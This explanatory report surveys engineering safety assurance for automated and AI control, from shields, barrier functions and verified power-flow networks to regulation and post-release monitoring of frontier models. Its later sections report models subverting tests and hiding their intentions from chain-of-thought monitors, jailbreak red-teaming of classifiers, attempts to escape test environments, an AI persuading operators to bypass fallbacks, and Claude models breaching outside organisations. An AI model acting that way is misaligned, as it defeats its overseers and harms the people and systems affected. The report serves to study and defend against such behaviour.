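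risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min risk(s′, a′).

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, the minimum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and the risk in an unsafe state is 1. The shield blocks every action whose risk is above a threshold δ.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this in small grid worlds, including one where an agent can slip into lava. With a shield and δ set to 0.01 or 0.001, the agent earned high rewards early in training, with only a few violations. Without a shield, it learned the task reasonably well but kept falling into the lava.

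The threshold applies to each action separately, so the risks can add up. If each of 100 actions carried an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one violation would be 63%. With a risk of 0.1% each, it would be about 10%. Setting δ to zero removes this problem if the model is right, but it may leave very few permitted actions.

Calculating the risk of every state also becomes impractical as systems grow. A system with 11 variables, each rounded to one of ten values, has 100 billion states. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) reduces the work by splitting the problem into parts that computers can solve in parallel.

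*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) relies on a backup controller that can return the system to a verified safe set. On the standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the method's measured safety probability was 1.000, above the 0.98 that its theorem guarantees. The figure for one competing method was 0.910.

The researchers also tried Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables and 3 control inputs. It stayed safe throughout, but the shield intervened at every step, so the result is evidence for the backup controller but doesn't show how well a shield works with a learned policy in charge. The researchers conclude that performance depends critically on the backup controller and the size of the verified safe set.

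### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function allows gentler corrections. Let h(x) be a number that is positive when the state x is safely inside the limits, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The function h is a control barrier function if, in every state with h(x) ≥ 0, some available command makes

dh/dt ≥ −α h(x),

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under that command and α is a positive constant. A safety filter passes on the complex controller's command if it satisfies the inequality, and otherwise substitutes the nearest command that does. After t seconds, h is then at least its starting value times e^(−αt), so it can get close to zero but never become negative.

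For the tank, h is 10 minus the level, and the inequality limits the rate of rise to α × (10 − level). With α = 0.02 per second, the water may rise at up to 0.02 metres a second when the level is 9 metres, 0.01 when it is 9.5, and 0.002 when it is 9.9. The filter therefore closes the valve gradually as the tank fills. These limits assume that the valve responds at once. If the valve is slow, the engineers have to apply the inequality to the highest level the water could reach before a command takes effect.

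The gradual response matters when a sudden switch would ruin the task. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* gives the example of a camera-guided robot that has to lift a bag without spilling its contents. A filter that switched abruptly to a safety policy prevented the spill but also stopped the robot from lifting the bag.

*Winning a Won Game* (2026) tested barrier functions on a much larger system, a four-legged robot with 36 state variables and 12 joint commands. The robot had to jump a 25-centimetre gap, with 1,000 simulated attempts for each of three filters. With the first filter, which only avoided unsafe states, the robot rarely completed the jump. With the second, which also required it to reach the far side, the robot often got across but was liable to fall on landing. The new filter required the robot to cross, land and then stay safe, and it succeeded significantly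 more often than the other two. It also worked on the real robot. These results are good experimental evidence, but they don't prove that the inequality holds in every state.

Few people could write a suitable h for 36 variables by hand, so researchers often train a neural network to represent it. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) notes that a barrier function gives no guarantee of correctness without formal verification. When a neural network represents the function, verifying it means proving an inequality about that network, which is difficult.

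Sometimes no command can prevent a failure. *FAITH* (2026) describes a learned filter for a robot that must keep out of a forbidden region. One version scored 100% for safety in a set of tests. The real robot stayed upright and outside the region after a moderate push. After a harder push it could not stay upright, and it fell away from the region while protecting its head and hands. A proof that the robot never falls would have to assume a limit on how hard anyone pushes it.

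### When the sensor is a neural network

Simplex, shields and barrier functions all rely on knowing the state of the controlled system. The tank's level sensor has a known error, but a self-driving car may have only a camera and a neural network to estimate the distance to the car in front, and nobody knows how wrong that estimate can be in fog. If the monitor uses the same estimate as the complex controller, one error can make both wrong. *GURU* reports a similar problem in nuclear plants, where the main worry about digital controls is a software fault shared by every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs.

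Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois has developed perception contracts to deal with uncertain estimates. A perception contract gives, for each true state x, a set M(x) of estimates that the network might produce. As Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it, the contract must meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in every state in the safe region R, and in all the weather and lighting conditions covered, the network's estimate is in M(x).
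- Correctness: if the controller receives any estimate in M(x), the plant stays in R.

Suppose a camera reads the tank's level from a painted scale, and M(x) contains every reading within 5 centimetres of the true level. Correctness is easy to prove with a threshold of 9.33 metres, because the true level is at most 9.38 metres whenever the reading is at most 9.33. Conformance is harder to establish, because the camera's readings must stay within 5 centimetres of the true level at night, in rain and with a spider on the lens.

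The true state is unknown during operation, so Miao and colleagues use the contract in reverse. Given an estimate, they find all the states that could have produced it and choose the control action for the riskiest one. They tested this on simulated cruise control, using 45 scenarios in which the original system had caused a safety violation. The correction prevented the violation in 33 of them (73%) and increased completion time by 2.8% on average.

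Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 failures to lapses in conformance. They had used another neural network to learn the reversed contract from data. The mathematics was sound, but it assumed that this contract always included the true state, and sometimes it did not. Mitra accepts this limit in Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), where he says the guarantee that a given network meets its bounds is statistical.

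Building a contract can still show engineers which conditions are dangerous. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) analysed two camera-based systems, an aircraft landing on a runway (6 state variables) and a drone flying through a series of gates (12). The method worked out the conditions in which the systems were safe and found that a low sun could make them unsafe. An operator could use that result to ban camera-guided landings at sunset.

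### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force protects its pilots with a fallback of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). A fighter pilot in a tight turn can black out, become disorientated or concentrate so hard on a target that they fly into the ground. Such crashes cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Auto GCAS treats the pilot as the complex controller. It predicts only where the aircraft is going and does not check whether the pilot is conscious.

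The system combines the aircraft's position and performance with a digital map of the terrain. When it predicts an imminent crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It waits until the last instant because Air Combat Command requires it to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. If it kept interrupting normal flying, pilots would have a reason to turn it off.

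Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since it entered service in late 2014. One was a student who lost consciousness during a training flight and came round as the aircraft was recovering. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. Both organisations helped develop the system, and a count of saves doesn't show how often it failed or pulled up unnecessarily. Still, these pilots would probably have died without it, and that is stronger evidence than any simulation. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported that the Navy would begin fitting the system to two more types of aircraft.

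The public case for Auto GCAS rests on flight tests and years of service, so it supports the architecture more than it supports formal proof. The system's success also depends on the terrain staying as mapped, whereas other aircraft move. Mid-air collisions account for about 24% of F-16 losses. AFRL has developed a version that avoids these too, but it needs each aircraft to transmit its position and speed. Before flight tests planned for 2022, AFRL said that this version still lacked a fast, encrypted data link suitable for operations.

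A fallback can also stay in control for much longer. Garmin's Autoland takes over a light aircraft when the pilot stops responding, finds an airport and lands there. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* describes its first real use, near Denver in December 2025, after a plane lost cabin pressure and air traffic controllers could not reach its two pilots.

### Does a general AI meet the conditions?

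The scheme has three requirements. Engineers must know which states are safe, a fallback must exist that keeps the system in them, and it must have enough time to act. A general AI that works through software, markets and people meets them only in part:

| Setting | Known safe region | Fallback | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | Level at most 10 metres | Open or shut the valve by a fixed rule | 31 seconds |
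| F-16 near the ground | Clear of mapped terrain | Roll level and pull up | Predictable from the aircraft's performance |
| AI that changes software | Only for narrow rules | Restore the old version | As long as needed, if changes wait for approval |
| AI that trades shares | Limits on holdings and losses | Sell, if anyone is buying | Depends on other traders |
| AI that advises people | No agreed definition | None once the person has acted | Only before the message is sent |

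Software is easier to control than an aircraft in one way, because most changes can wait. If an AI agent proposes a new setting for a server, a gate can hold it for an hour while other programs or people examine it. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes such a gate for AI agents that manage cloud computing. The gate can strictly enforce the approval procedure, but the judgement that a change is right remains probabilistic. If the judgement is wrong, the operator can often restore an earlier version of the server, but this won't make a stolen password secret again or reverse a payment.

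In a market, the fallback may fail when the trader needs it. Suppose an AI holds shares worth $100 million and its fallback sells 5% of the original holding each minute, so selling everything takes 20 minutes. If the price falls each minute by 1% of its starting value, the sale loses about $10 million. If other traders are selling too and the price falls twice as fast, it loses about $20 million. Engineers can measure the maximum flow through the pipe in the tank example, but nothing comparable limits how fast frightened traders sell, so a firm can set a loss limit but cannot prove that its fallback will keep losses within it.

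Harm is hardest to prevent when the model acts through people. If the water company's language model persuades a technician to bypass the valve code, switching the model off afterwards does not change the technician's mind. A filter could hold the e-mail back before he reads it, but nobody has a formula for recognising a dangerous e-mail. Switching the model off could also do harm if the operators depended on it during an emergency.

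Simplex also assumes that the complex controller can affect the plant only through commands the engineers have modelled, and a general AI can violate this assumption. Auto GCAS, for example, lets a pilot cancel a recovery with an override. If a general AI ran a plant with a similar override, it could bypass the fallback by persuading the person in charge to use it.

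## AI in power, transport, water and other critical infrastructure

Power stations, waterworks and railways run on operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. Operators now use AI at several levels of it, from the sensors to the offices. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency CISA issued with eight partner agencies on 3 December 2025, sorts these uses by level. Predictive models usually work near the equipment, while language models usually work in the offices, sometimes on data copied out of the plant.

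### Advice, control and agents

In most of the uses CISA lists, AI advises operators. A model looks for early signs that a machine is failing, and a person decides whether to repair it. In CISA's example, a fictional company wants 30 days' warning of generator failures and hopes to cut downtime by 25%. If the model is wrong, the company may replace a part too early.

AI may soon advise grid operators on more urgent decisions. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes US government funding for AI that supports operators in real time and speeds up studies of new grid connections. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* reports that a US national laboratory and Amazon are testing tools that could help operators choose which lines to shut off during a wildfire. Because language models make things up, these tools combine them with knowledge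 of how electricity flows. According to MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026), a manager at another laboratory, Argonne, said that a new AI model of the grid, in its developer's own demonstrations, had done computations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can.

In closed-loop control, the AI sends commands without waiting for a person. CISA reports that some modern industrial controllers run small pre-trained models that balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. Suppliers increasingly build AI into their devices, and CISA expects future devices to use it to modify control. In *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation* (Larson, 2026), a Siemens Energy manager argues that AI in power plants depends on trusted control and cybersecurity, though his company sells plant control systems.

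CISA describes language-model agents as working mainly on business networks, where they help with office work. It advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. But an agent with no connection to a plant can still affect it. For example, if the agent postpones a pump's inspection from March to June, the pump may fail in May from a fault the inspection would have caught.

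Reliance on AI can also make the people overseeing it less able to catch its mistakes. CISA warns that operators may lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York audited its utilities' use of AI and cited "growing dependency" as a risk.

### Proofs for railways and industrial controllers

Railways have some of the longest experience with formal verification. The driverless line 14 of the Paris metro opened in October 1998 with safety software developed using the B method, in which engineers refine an abstract specification into a program in many small steps and prove each step. Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020), in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry*, report that line 14 needed 110,000 lines of B, which tools translated into 86,000 lines of Ada. After the proof, nobody found a bug in this software during testing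 or in more than 20 years of service. The paper comes from ClearSy, a company that sells this kind of work, but few verified systems have such a long record.

The proofs cover two main jobs. The interlocking program stops two trains from entering the same section of track, and the automatic pilot applies the emergency brake if a train goes too fast. Lecomte and colleagues describe a typical automatic pilot whose proof has 23,000 parts. Software proved 83% of them automatically, and people had to guide the proofs of the other 3,900 or so. The proof did not cover the project's 110,000 lines of handwritten code for functions that were not critical to safety.

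An interlocking program also needs data about each station, such as which signals protect which tracks. Belgian engineers prepared this data by hand, according to *Verification of railway interlocking systems* (2015). A reviewer can easily spot a missing condition for a green light, but some errors involving route commands are much harder to find, and testers cannot try every scenario.

Software can check such data against formal rules. On some metro projects, people used to spend more than six months checking 100,000 items against 1,000 rules, while the items kept changing. Lecomte and colleagues report that software cut this to minutes, not counting the time to write the rules.

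Engineers have also tried to prove the safety of a whole signalling system. They first put everything into one model, but it was too long to manage and still lacked necessary details, such as how a train measures the distance it has travelled. For New York's line 7, they instead wrote down the argument for why trains cannot collide and formalised it as separate models of one or two pages each. These models covered operating procedures as well as computers. Paris now uses this approach for all its new automatic metro lines.

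A metro suits this approach because one organisation controls the trains, the tracks and the rules for staff. But Lecomte and colleagues stress that verified software alone does not make a system safe, because the hardware that runs it can fail.

The B method also works for programmable logic controllers, the small rugged computers that operate doors, pumps and valves. ClearSy has used the method for platform screen doors, and a door controller that the company helped install in Stockholm in 2017 is certified to the highest safety level in the railway standards. The HyPLC proof for a water-treatment testbed was also about code for such controllers.

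Such proofs remain uncommon outside railways. In ClearSy's experience, companies adopt formal methods only if a standard or a customer requires them, or if the methods make a process about ten times faster. All the verified railway software follows rules that engineers wrote, so these proofs offer little guidance on how to verify a controller that learned from data.

### Neural networks for power flow

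Grid operators regularly decide how much power each generator should supply. Finding the cheapest combination that meets demand and keeps every generator, line and voltage within its limits is called the optimal power flow problem. Solving it for a large grid takes a lot of computation, so researchers train neural networks to approximate the solutions.

Spyros Chatzivasileiadis's group at the Technical University of Denmark studies how wrong such a network can be. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) computed the first guaranteed limits on worst-case error, which could be ten times as large as the worst errors that conventional methods had found. The worst predictions occurred at the edges of the training range, so training a network on a wider range of demand than it would face in use could improve the guarantees.

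Limits on power lines were harder to check because the equations multiply voltages by currents. In *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*, Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022) cite an earlier attempt on a grid with 39 buses, the points where lines, generators and consumers connect. The solver had not found the exact worst case after five hours.

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, worked with power systems of up to 793 buses. Their network predicts the voltage at every bus from the demand at every load, and standard equations then give the line currents and generator outputs. During training, the fast version of CROWN computes an upper bound on each constraint violation for all demands between 60% and 100% of nominal, and large bounds are penalised along with ordinary errors.

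After training, the researchers use α,β-CROWN to find the smallest upper limit on the violation that they can prove. They check whether the violation can exceed some value v. If α,β-CROWN proves that it can't, they try a smaller v. If the tool finds a counterexample, they try a larger one. If it runs out of time, they keep the smallest value proved so far, which is still a correct upper limit.

The table shows the voltage results. A violation of 0.10 means a voltage is outside its permitted range by 10% of its normal value.

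| Buses | Proved limit, ordinary training | Proved limit, new training | Worst violation in 5,000 tests, new training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 3.44 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 118 | 1.32 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| 300 | 2.73 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 793 | 53.0 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

With ordinary training, the proof for the largest grid allows a voltage 53 times its normal value, which is useless to an operator. The new training reduces this limit by a factor of about 150. The true worst case lies between the lower limit from tests and the upper limit from the proof, which are 0.05 and 0.35 for 793 buses. Some of this gap comes from the verifier, since the proved limits stayed loose even when the researchers shrank the range of demand to almost nothing.

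Giraud and colleagues describe their work as the first to verify all operating limits for networks of this kind on large grids. They proved a maximum size for each violation, which does not guarantee that the limits always hold. For the 57-bus grid, they did prove that no line is ever overloaded. For the 793-bus grid, they acknowledge that a voltage violation of 0.35 may still be too large for wide use.

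A generator can also receive a command outside its range, but a few lines of code can cut it back to the nearest permitted value. On the largest grid, the proved upper bound on this violation is 4.66 units, or 466 megawatts if one unit is the usual 100 megawatts. A cut that large would protect the generator but leave the grid short of power. Voltages and line flows are harder to correct because they result from the whole grid's behaviour and nobody sets them directly.

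The new training increased guaranteed safety but made the network's predictions less accurate. For the 793-bus grid, the predicted voltages implied power at individual loads that was off by about 15% on average, up from about 10%. However, the network was about 60,000 times faster than a conventional solver.

These proofs cover one moment at a time, so they don't limit how quickly a generator has to change its output between schedules. Giraud and colleagues leave that for future work. Proofs about how a grid behaves after a disturbance are even harder. *Closing the Loop* (2022) found its model of a planned North Sea wind hub too complex for a guarantee of this kind.

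Another approach adds a repair layer that turns the network's prediction into a feasible solution, so the final answer always obeys the limits (Van Hentenryck, 2025, *Optimization Learning*). Suppose a network schedules 980 megawatts for a demand of 1,000, and the generators have 200 megawatts to spare. A repair layer could raise each generator by 10% of its own spare capacity, which supplies the missing 20 megawatts without exceeding any generator's limit. A proof of this step depends only on the repair formula and enough total capacity, so it holds whatever the network predicts.

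### Obstacles to proving a whole plant

Many plants still use decades-old equipment whose specification may be missing or may no longer match what the equipment does. CISA notes that older equipment often lacks standard data formats, which makes it difficult to collect data for an AI system. Engineers can put a small verified device between an old controller and the network, an approach ARIA wants to fund. They can then prove which commands reach the controller, but not what it does with them.

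Suppliers often keep their code secret. CISA advises operators to demand details of any AI in a product, including a list of its software components and where the models run. The component list helps an operator find components with known flaws. To prove something about the product, engineers would also need its code or a trustworthy specification of its behaviour. A proof from the supplier would help only if the operator could confirm that it applied to the actual device.

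Proofs about separate plants can rest on conflicting assumptions. Suppose two towns draw water from one main that delivers 60 litres a second. Each town has proved that its tank will never run dry, assuming that at least 40 litres a second flow in whenever its valve is open. Both proofs are correct, but if the towns open their valves at the same time, each gets about 30 litres a second and both tanks may run dry. To prevent this, the towns need a joint model or a rule for sharing the main, and someone with authority over both has to enforce it.

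People can also change what the system does. A technician may bypass a safety device to keep the water running, or type in a setting meant for another pump. CISA wants operators to be able to return to manual control if an AI system fails, but a proof about the automatic controller stops applying once they take over. Adding manual control to the model would require assumptions about how people behave in an emergency.

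Attackers look for actions that the model leaves out. Many older industrial protocols do not check who sent a command, so an intruder on the network can pose as the controller and issue commands. POWER Magazine's *Project Glasswing* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system widely used in firewalls. It also cites a claim by the security company Palo Alto Networks that the fastest AI-assisted attacks take 25 minutes from entry to data theft. Utilities often take days to install a software fix.

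Even a correct proof becomes outdated when the plant changes. A larger pump may raise inflow above the assumed maximum, and a new building may raise demand above the assumed range. The railway data checks can be kept current because software can rerun them in minutes. A proof that takes experts months to repair will often be out of date, so operators need a record of which changes invalidate which assumptions.

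### What the authorities ask for

In voluntary guidance, CISA advises operators to test an AI system on separate equipment before connecting it to the live plant, then log its inputs and outputs and watch for declining accuracy. It also advises them to set thresholds at which the plant returns to control without AI, and to send data out of the plant without giving the AI system permanent access. The guidance does not call for formal proof.

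CISA also tells operators to compare a model's false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose 10 of a company's 1,000 pumps will fail this month, and a model with a 5% false positive rate flags 9 of them. It will also flag about 50 healthy pumps, so about 85% of its alarms will be false. Operators who investigate every alarm may learn to ignore the model.

CISA wants a person in the loop for critical actions, but it also warns that problems in active control can escalate before operators notice. In the earlier grid example, losing one power station lowers the frequency from 50 to 49.5 hertz in three seconds. No operator can study and approve a response that quickly, so the grid needs an automatic fallback.

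EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. They build on its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. In a 2026 paper, EASA says it expects evidence that a system works safely within its declared operating conditions. This evidence includes verification, robustness testing, performance monitoring and control over changes. In aviation, verification covers tests, reviews and analysis, so a developer could submit a formal proof but does not have to.

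Nuclear regulators in Canada, Britain and the United States published a joint paper on AI in September 2024. They advised developers to start from established nuclear safety engineering, to consider how much the AI does on its own and what would happen if it failed, and to manage the system throughout its life. The paper creates no new requirements and does not make formal proof a condition of approval.

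The EU AI Act is binding and, as adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Its preamble gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that not all AI in these sectors is high-risk. A tool that only drafts reports for managers probably would not be.

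The provider of a high-risk system must test it before sale against measures and thresholds set in advance. The system must keep logs, and the people in charge must be able to override or stop it. The provider must also run a post-market monitoring plan, collecting and analysing data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. If an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, the provider must report it within two days. For infrastructure systems of this type, the provider can assess compliance without an outside body.

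These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. For AI that is a safety component of a product covered by EU product law, such as a machine, DLA Piper gives the new date as 2 August 2028.

| Source | Legal force | Formal proof | Testing | Monitoring | Human control |
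|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and partners | Voluntary | Not requested | On separate equipment first | Inputs, outputs and loss of accuracy | Approval of critical actions, return to manual control |
| EASA | Proposed rules | Optional evidence | Function and robustness | Performance in use | Oversight in line with the AI Act |
| Nuclear regulators | Advice | Not required | Through existing safety practice | Throughout the system's life | Depends on the AI's role |
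| EU AI Act | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not required | Before sale, against set thresholds | Provider's plan for the system's whole life | Power to override or stop |

European railway standards strongly recommend formal methods, according to *Verification of railway interlocking systems*. Railway engineers had working proof tools and decades of experience with fixed rules. A regulator that required a proof for every learned controller today would in effect ban most of them, because even the best results for power flow leave violations that operators could not accept.

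### Two AI systems in one control room

Suppose a regional grid company installs two AI systems in its control room. A small neural network, like the one Giraud and colleagues trained, sets the generators' output every five minutes. A general agent based on a frontier model reads alarms and maintenance records, drafts instructions for switching lines on and off, and e-mails the repair crews.

| What the company might want to prove | Power-flow network | General agent |
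|---|---|---|
| Commands stay within each generator's range | Yes, with a few lines of code that limit them | Yes, if its commands pass through the same code |
| Voltages and lines stay within their limits | Only a maximum violation, for stated demands | Only for commands that a separate gate checks against a grid model |
| The system cannot reach other equipment | Yes, under assumptions about the hardware | Yes for network connections, but it can still ask people to act |
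| The approved model is running | Yes, by attestation or by rerunning it | By attestation, or by a costly proof for a modified model |
| Its messages are true | It sends only numbers | No |

The network's guarantees depend on conditions that a monitor can check. If a factory closes for the weekend and its demand falls below 60% of nominal, the guarantees no longer apply. They also assume a fixed layout of lines, so they don't apply when an operator takes a line out for repair. In both cases, the monitor can reject the network's answer and call the conventional solver.

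Engineers can prove more about a small controller that acts continuously, such as one that steadies a single generator's voltage. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) shows how to use alpha-beta-CROWN to prove that such a controller returns a system to its normal state after a disturbance, or keeps it out of unsafe states. These proofs require equations describing how the equipment behaves, which a generator's manufacturer can usually supply.

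The company can prove more about the agent's access than about its other properties. With an isolated partition and a gate that checks each command against the grid model, the agent cannot overload a line by issuing a command itself, as long as the assumptions about the hardware and the grid hold.

The agent could still endanger people through its e-mails. For example, it could tell a repair crew that a line is switched off when it is live. Neither the isolation proof nor the gate would stop this message, because it breaks no access rule and contains no command to the grid. The company could require the software to attach the line's measured state to every such message, but the sensor could be wrong or the line could be switched on before the crew arrives. The crew's best protection is to lock the switch open, test the line for voltage and earth it before anyone touches it.

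## Monitoring frontier models after release

The grid company's agent runs on a frontier model that the model's developer also provides to many other customers. No proof guarantees that the agent's e-mails are true, but each one passes through the developer's servers before it reaches a repair crew. Software on those servers can monitor four signals: the model's input and output text, its internal activations, its written reasoning, and its actions.

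### Requests and replies

The most widely used monitors are classifiers that score text for harm. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first version, in which one classifier read the user's request and another read the model's reply. It caused extra refusals in 0.38% of 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's chat service. It also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

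*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads each reply together with the request. The classifier scores the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes it, so software can stop a harmful answer before it is finished, without waiting for a person.

This classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the old pair, so the researchers put a smaller one in front of it. The smaller classifier uses a third as much compute, reads all the traffic, and passes about a tenth of it to the large one. Together, the two stages use about 43% of the compute the large classifier would need to read everything (1/3 + 0.1).

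Anthropic tested these systems by paying people to try to make them answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five. The attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system, 2 in 226,000 to the single classifier, and 5 in 569,000 to the two-stage version. The single classifier's low count may be due to chance, but the two newer systems together had 7, compared with about 15 expected at the old system's rate. The comparison is approximate because the questions and payments changed between tests.

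### Internal activations

As a language model processes each token, it computes lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score, with a high score indicating harm. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over several consecutive tokens during training, because one odd token could otherwise make the probe flag a harmless reply.

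The final system screens all traffic with a probe, then uses a probe combined with a separate classifier to judge the exchanges that the screen flags. It used less than one-fortieth of the computation that the single large classifier needed. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges.

In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack on this system that got all eight answers in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. But experts working outside the payment scheme found such attacks on the earlier two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The results support Vassilev's advice to keep searching for new attacks, whether or not his proof is correct.

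Only someone who runs the model can read its activations. The grid company could run its own classifier on the agent's e-mails, but it would have to rely on the developer for a probe.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) showed that a second language model could read these steps and detect when the first model was subverting tests, deceiving users or giving up on hard problems. When the researchers penalised bad thoughts during training, most of the misbehaviour continued, but the model hid its intentions.

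Developers therefore try to keep the chain of thought out of training, but they don't always succeed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discloses that a fraction of the company's runs trained on the chain of thought by accident, and traces the problem to several configuration errors.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* scores a monitor by multiplying its recall by the share of harmless cases it does not flag. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The researchers used GPT-5 as the monitor and found that longer reasoning tended to be easier to monitor. OpenAI later released some of the tests, with results for GPT-5.4. The company has since reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model from September 2026.

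This score is useful for comparing models, but it gives missed detections and false alarms equal weight. A monitor with 99% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate scores 0.989. So does one with 99.9% recall and a 1% false positive rate, although the second would raise ten times as many false alarms.

Reading the chain of thought usually takes longer than running a probe, and people often make the final decision. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

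### Sequences of actions

An agent's actions can each look routine but be dangerous in combination. The grid company's agent might close a maintenance ticket, update a switching schedule and e-mail a crew. Each action is part of its job, but together they could send the crew to a live line.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company met this problem with an internal model built to work alone for long periods. It paused access and added a monitor that reads the whole session so far. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue. Leaving that decision to the user makes sense when the model is disobeying them, but a user who is deliberately misusing the model would tell it to continue.

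OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It published no rates, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays, so the test is weak evidence of what share of misbehaviour the monitor catches.

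Anthropic's newest monitor for security tests acts sooner. It looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a developer handles a million sessions a day, of which one in 100,000 is harmful. Its monitor flags 99% of harmful sessions and 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day, it flags on average 9.9 of the 10 harmful sessions and about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones, so only about 1% of the sessions it flags are harmful.

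In general, if p is the share of sessions that are harmful, r the recall and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

When harm is rare, this share depends mostly on how f compares with p. The table keeps recall at 99% and changes only the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
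| 0.38% | 3,800 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 2% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

The rates of 0.38% and 0.05% match the published figures for Anthropic's first and latest classifiers, assuming nearly all the traffic was harmless. Applying them to whole sessions also assumes one exchange per session. A session with 20 exchanges, each with an independent 0.05% chance of a false alarm, would trigger at least one about 1% of the time.

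Whether this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If the software only refuses to answer, 1,000 users a day get an unnecessary refusal, which most developers would accept. But a person needs to check the alarm before the developer closes an account or calls the police. At ten minutes per alarm, checking them all takes 168 hours a day, or 21 reviewers working eight-hour shifts, and each reviewer would see a real case about every other day.

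People in that position may start to assume that alarms are false. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

A second automated stage can reduce reviewers' load. If it keeps 95% of the real alarms and only 2% of the false ones, reviewers get about 9 real cases and 20 false ones a day, but overall recall falls from 99% to 94%.

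Recall on real traffic is also very hard to measure, because nobody knows how many harmful sessions the monitor missed. Suppose the developer reads 10,000 unflagged sessions chosen at random. Even if the monitor caught only half of the harmful sessions, that sample would contain an average of 0.05 missed sessions. The developer would almost certainly find nothing, just as it would if recall were 99%.

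Developers therefore estimate recall from staged attacks and known incidents, which may differ from future ones. The tests may also cover only part of the system. Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) three days after publication to clarify that its testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. These cases are good evidence that monitoring catches some serious misuse, but we can't determine from them what share it catches.

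### Detection delays in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show how long harmful behaviour by AI agents can go unnoticed. Those at Hugging Face and Anthropic happened during the developers' own tests, with the usual safeguards deliberately turned off, so they are better evidence about how companies monitor their internal work than about how they monitor public services.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Delay |
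|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | 6 to 8 months |
| Other Claude models breach three organisations | From April | 24 July | Up to about 3 or 4 months |
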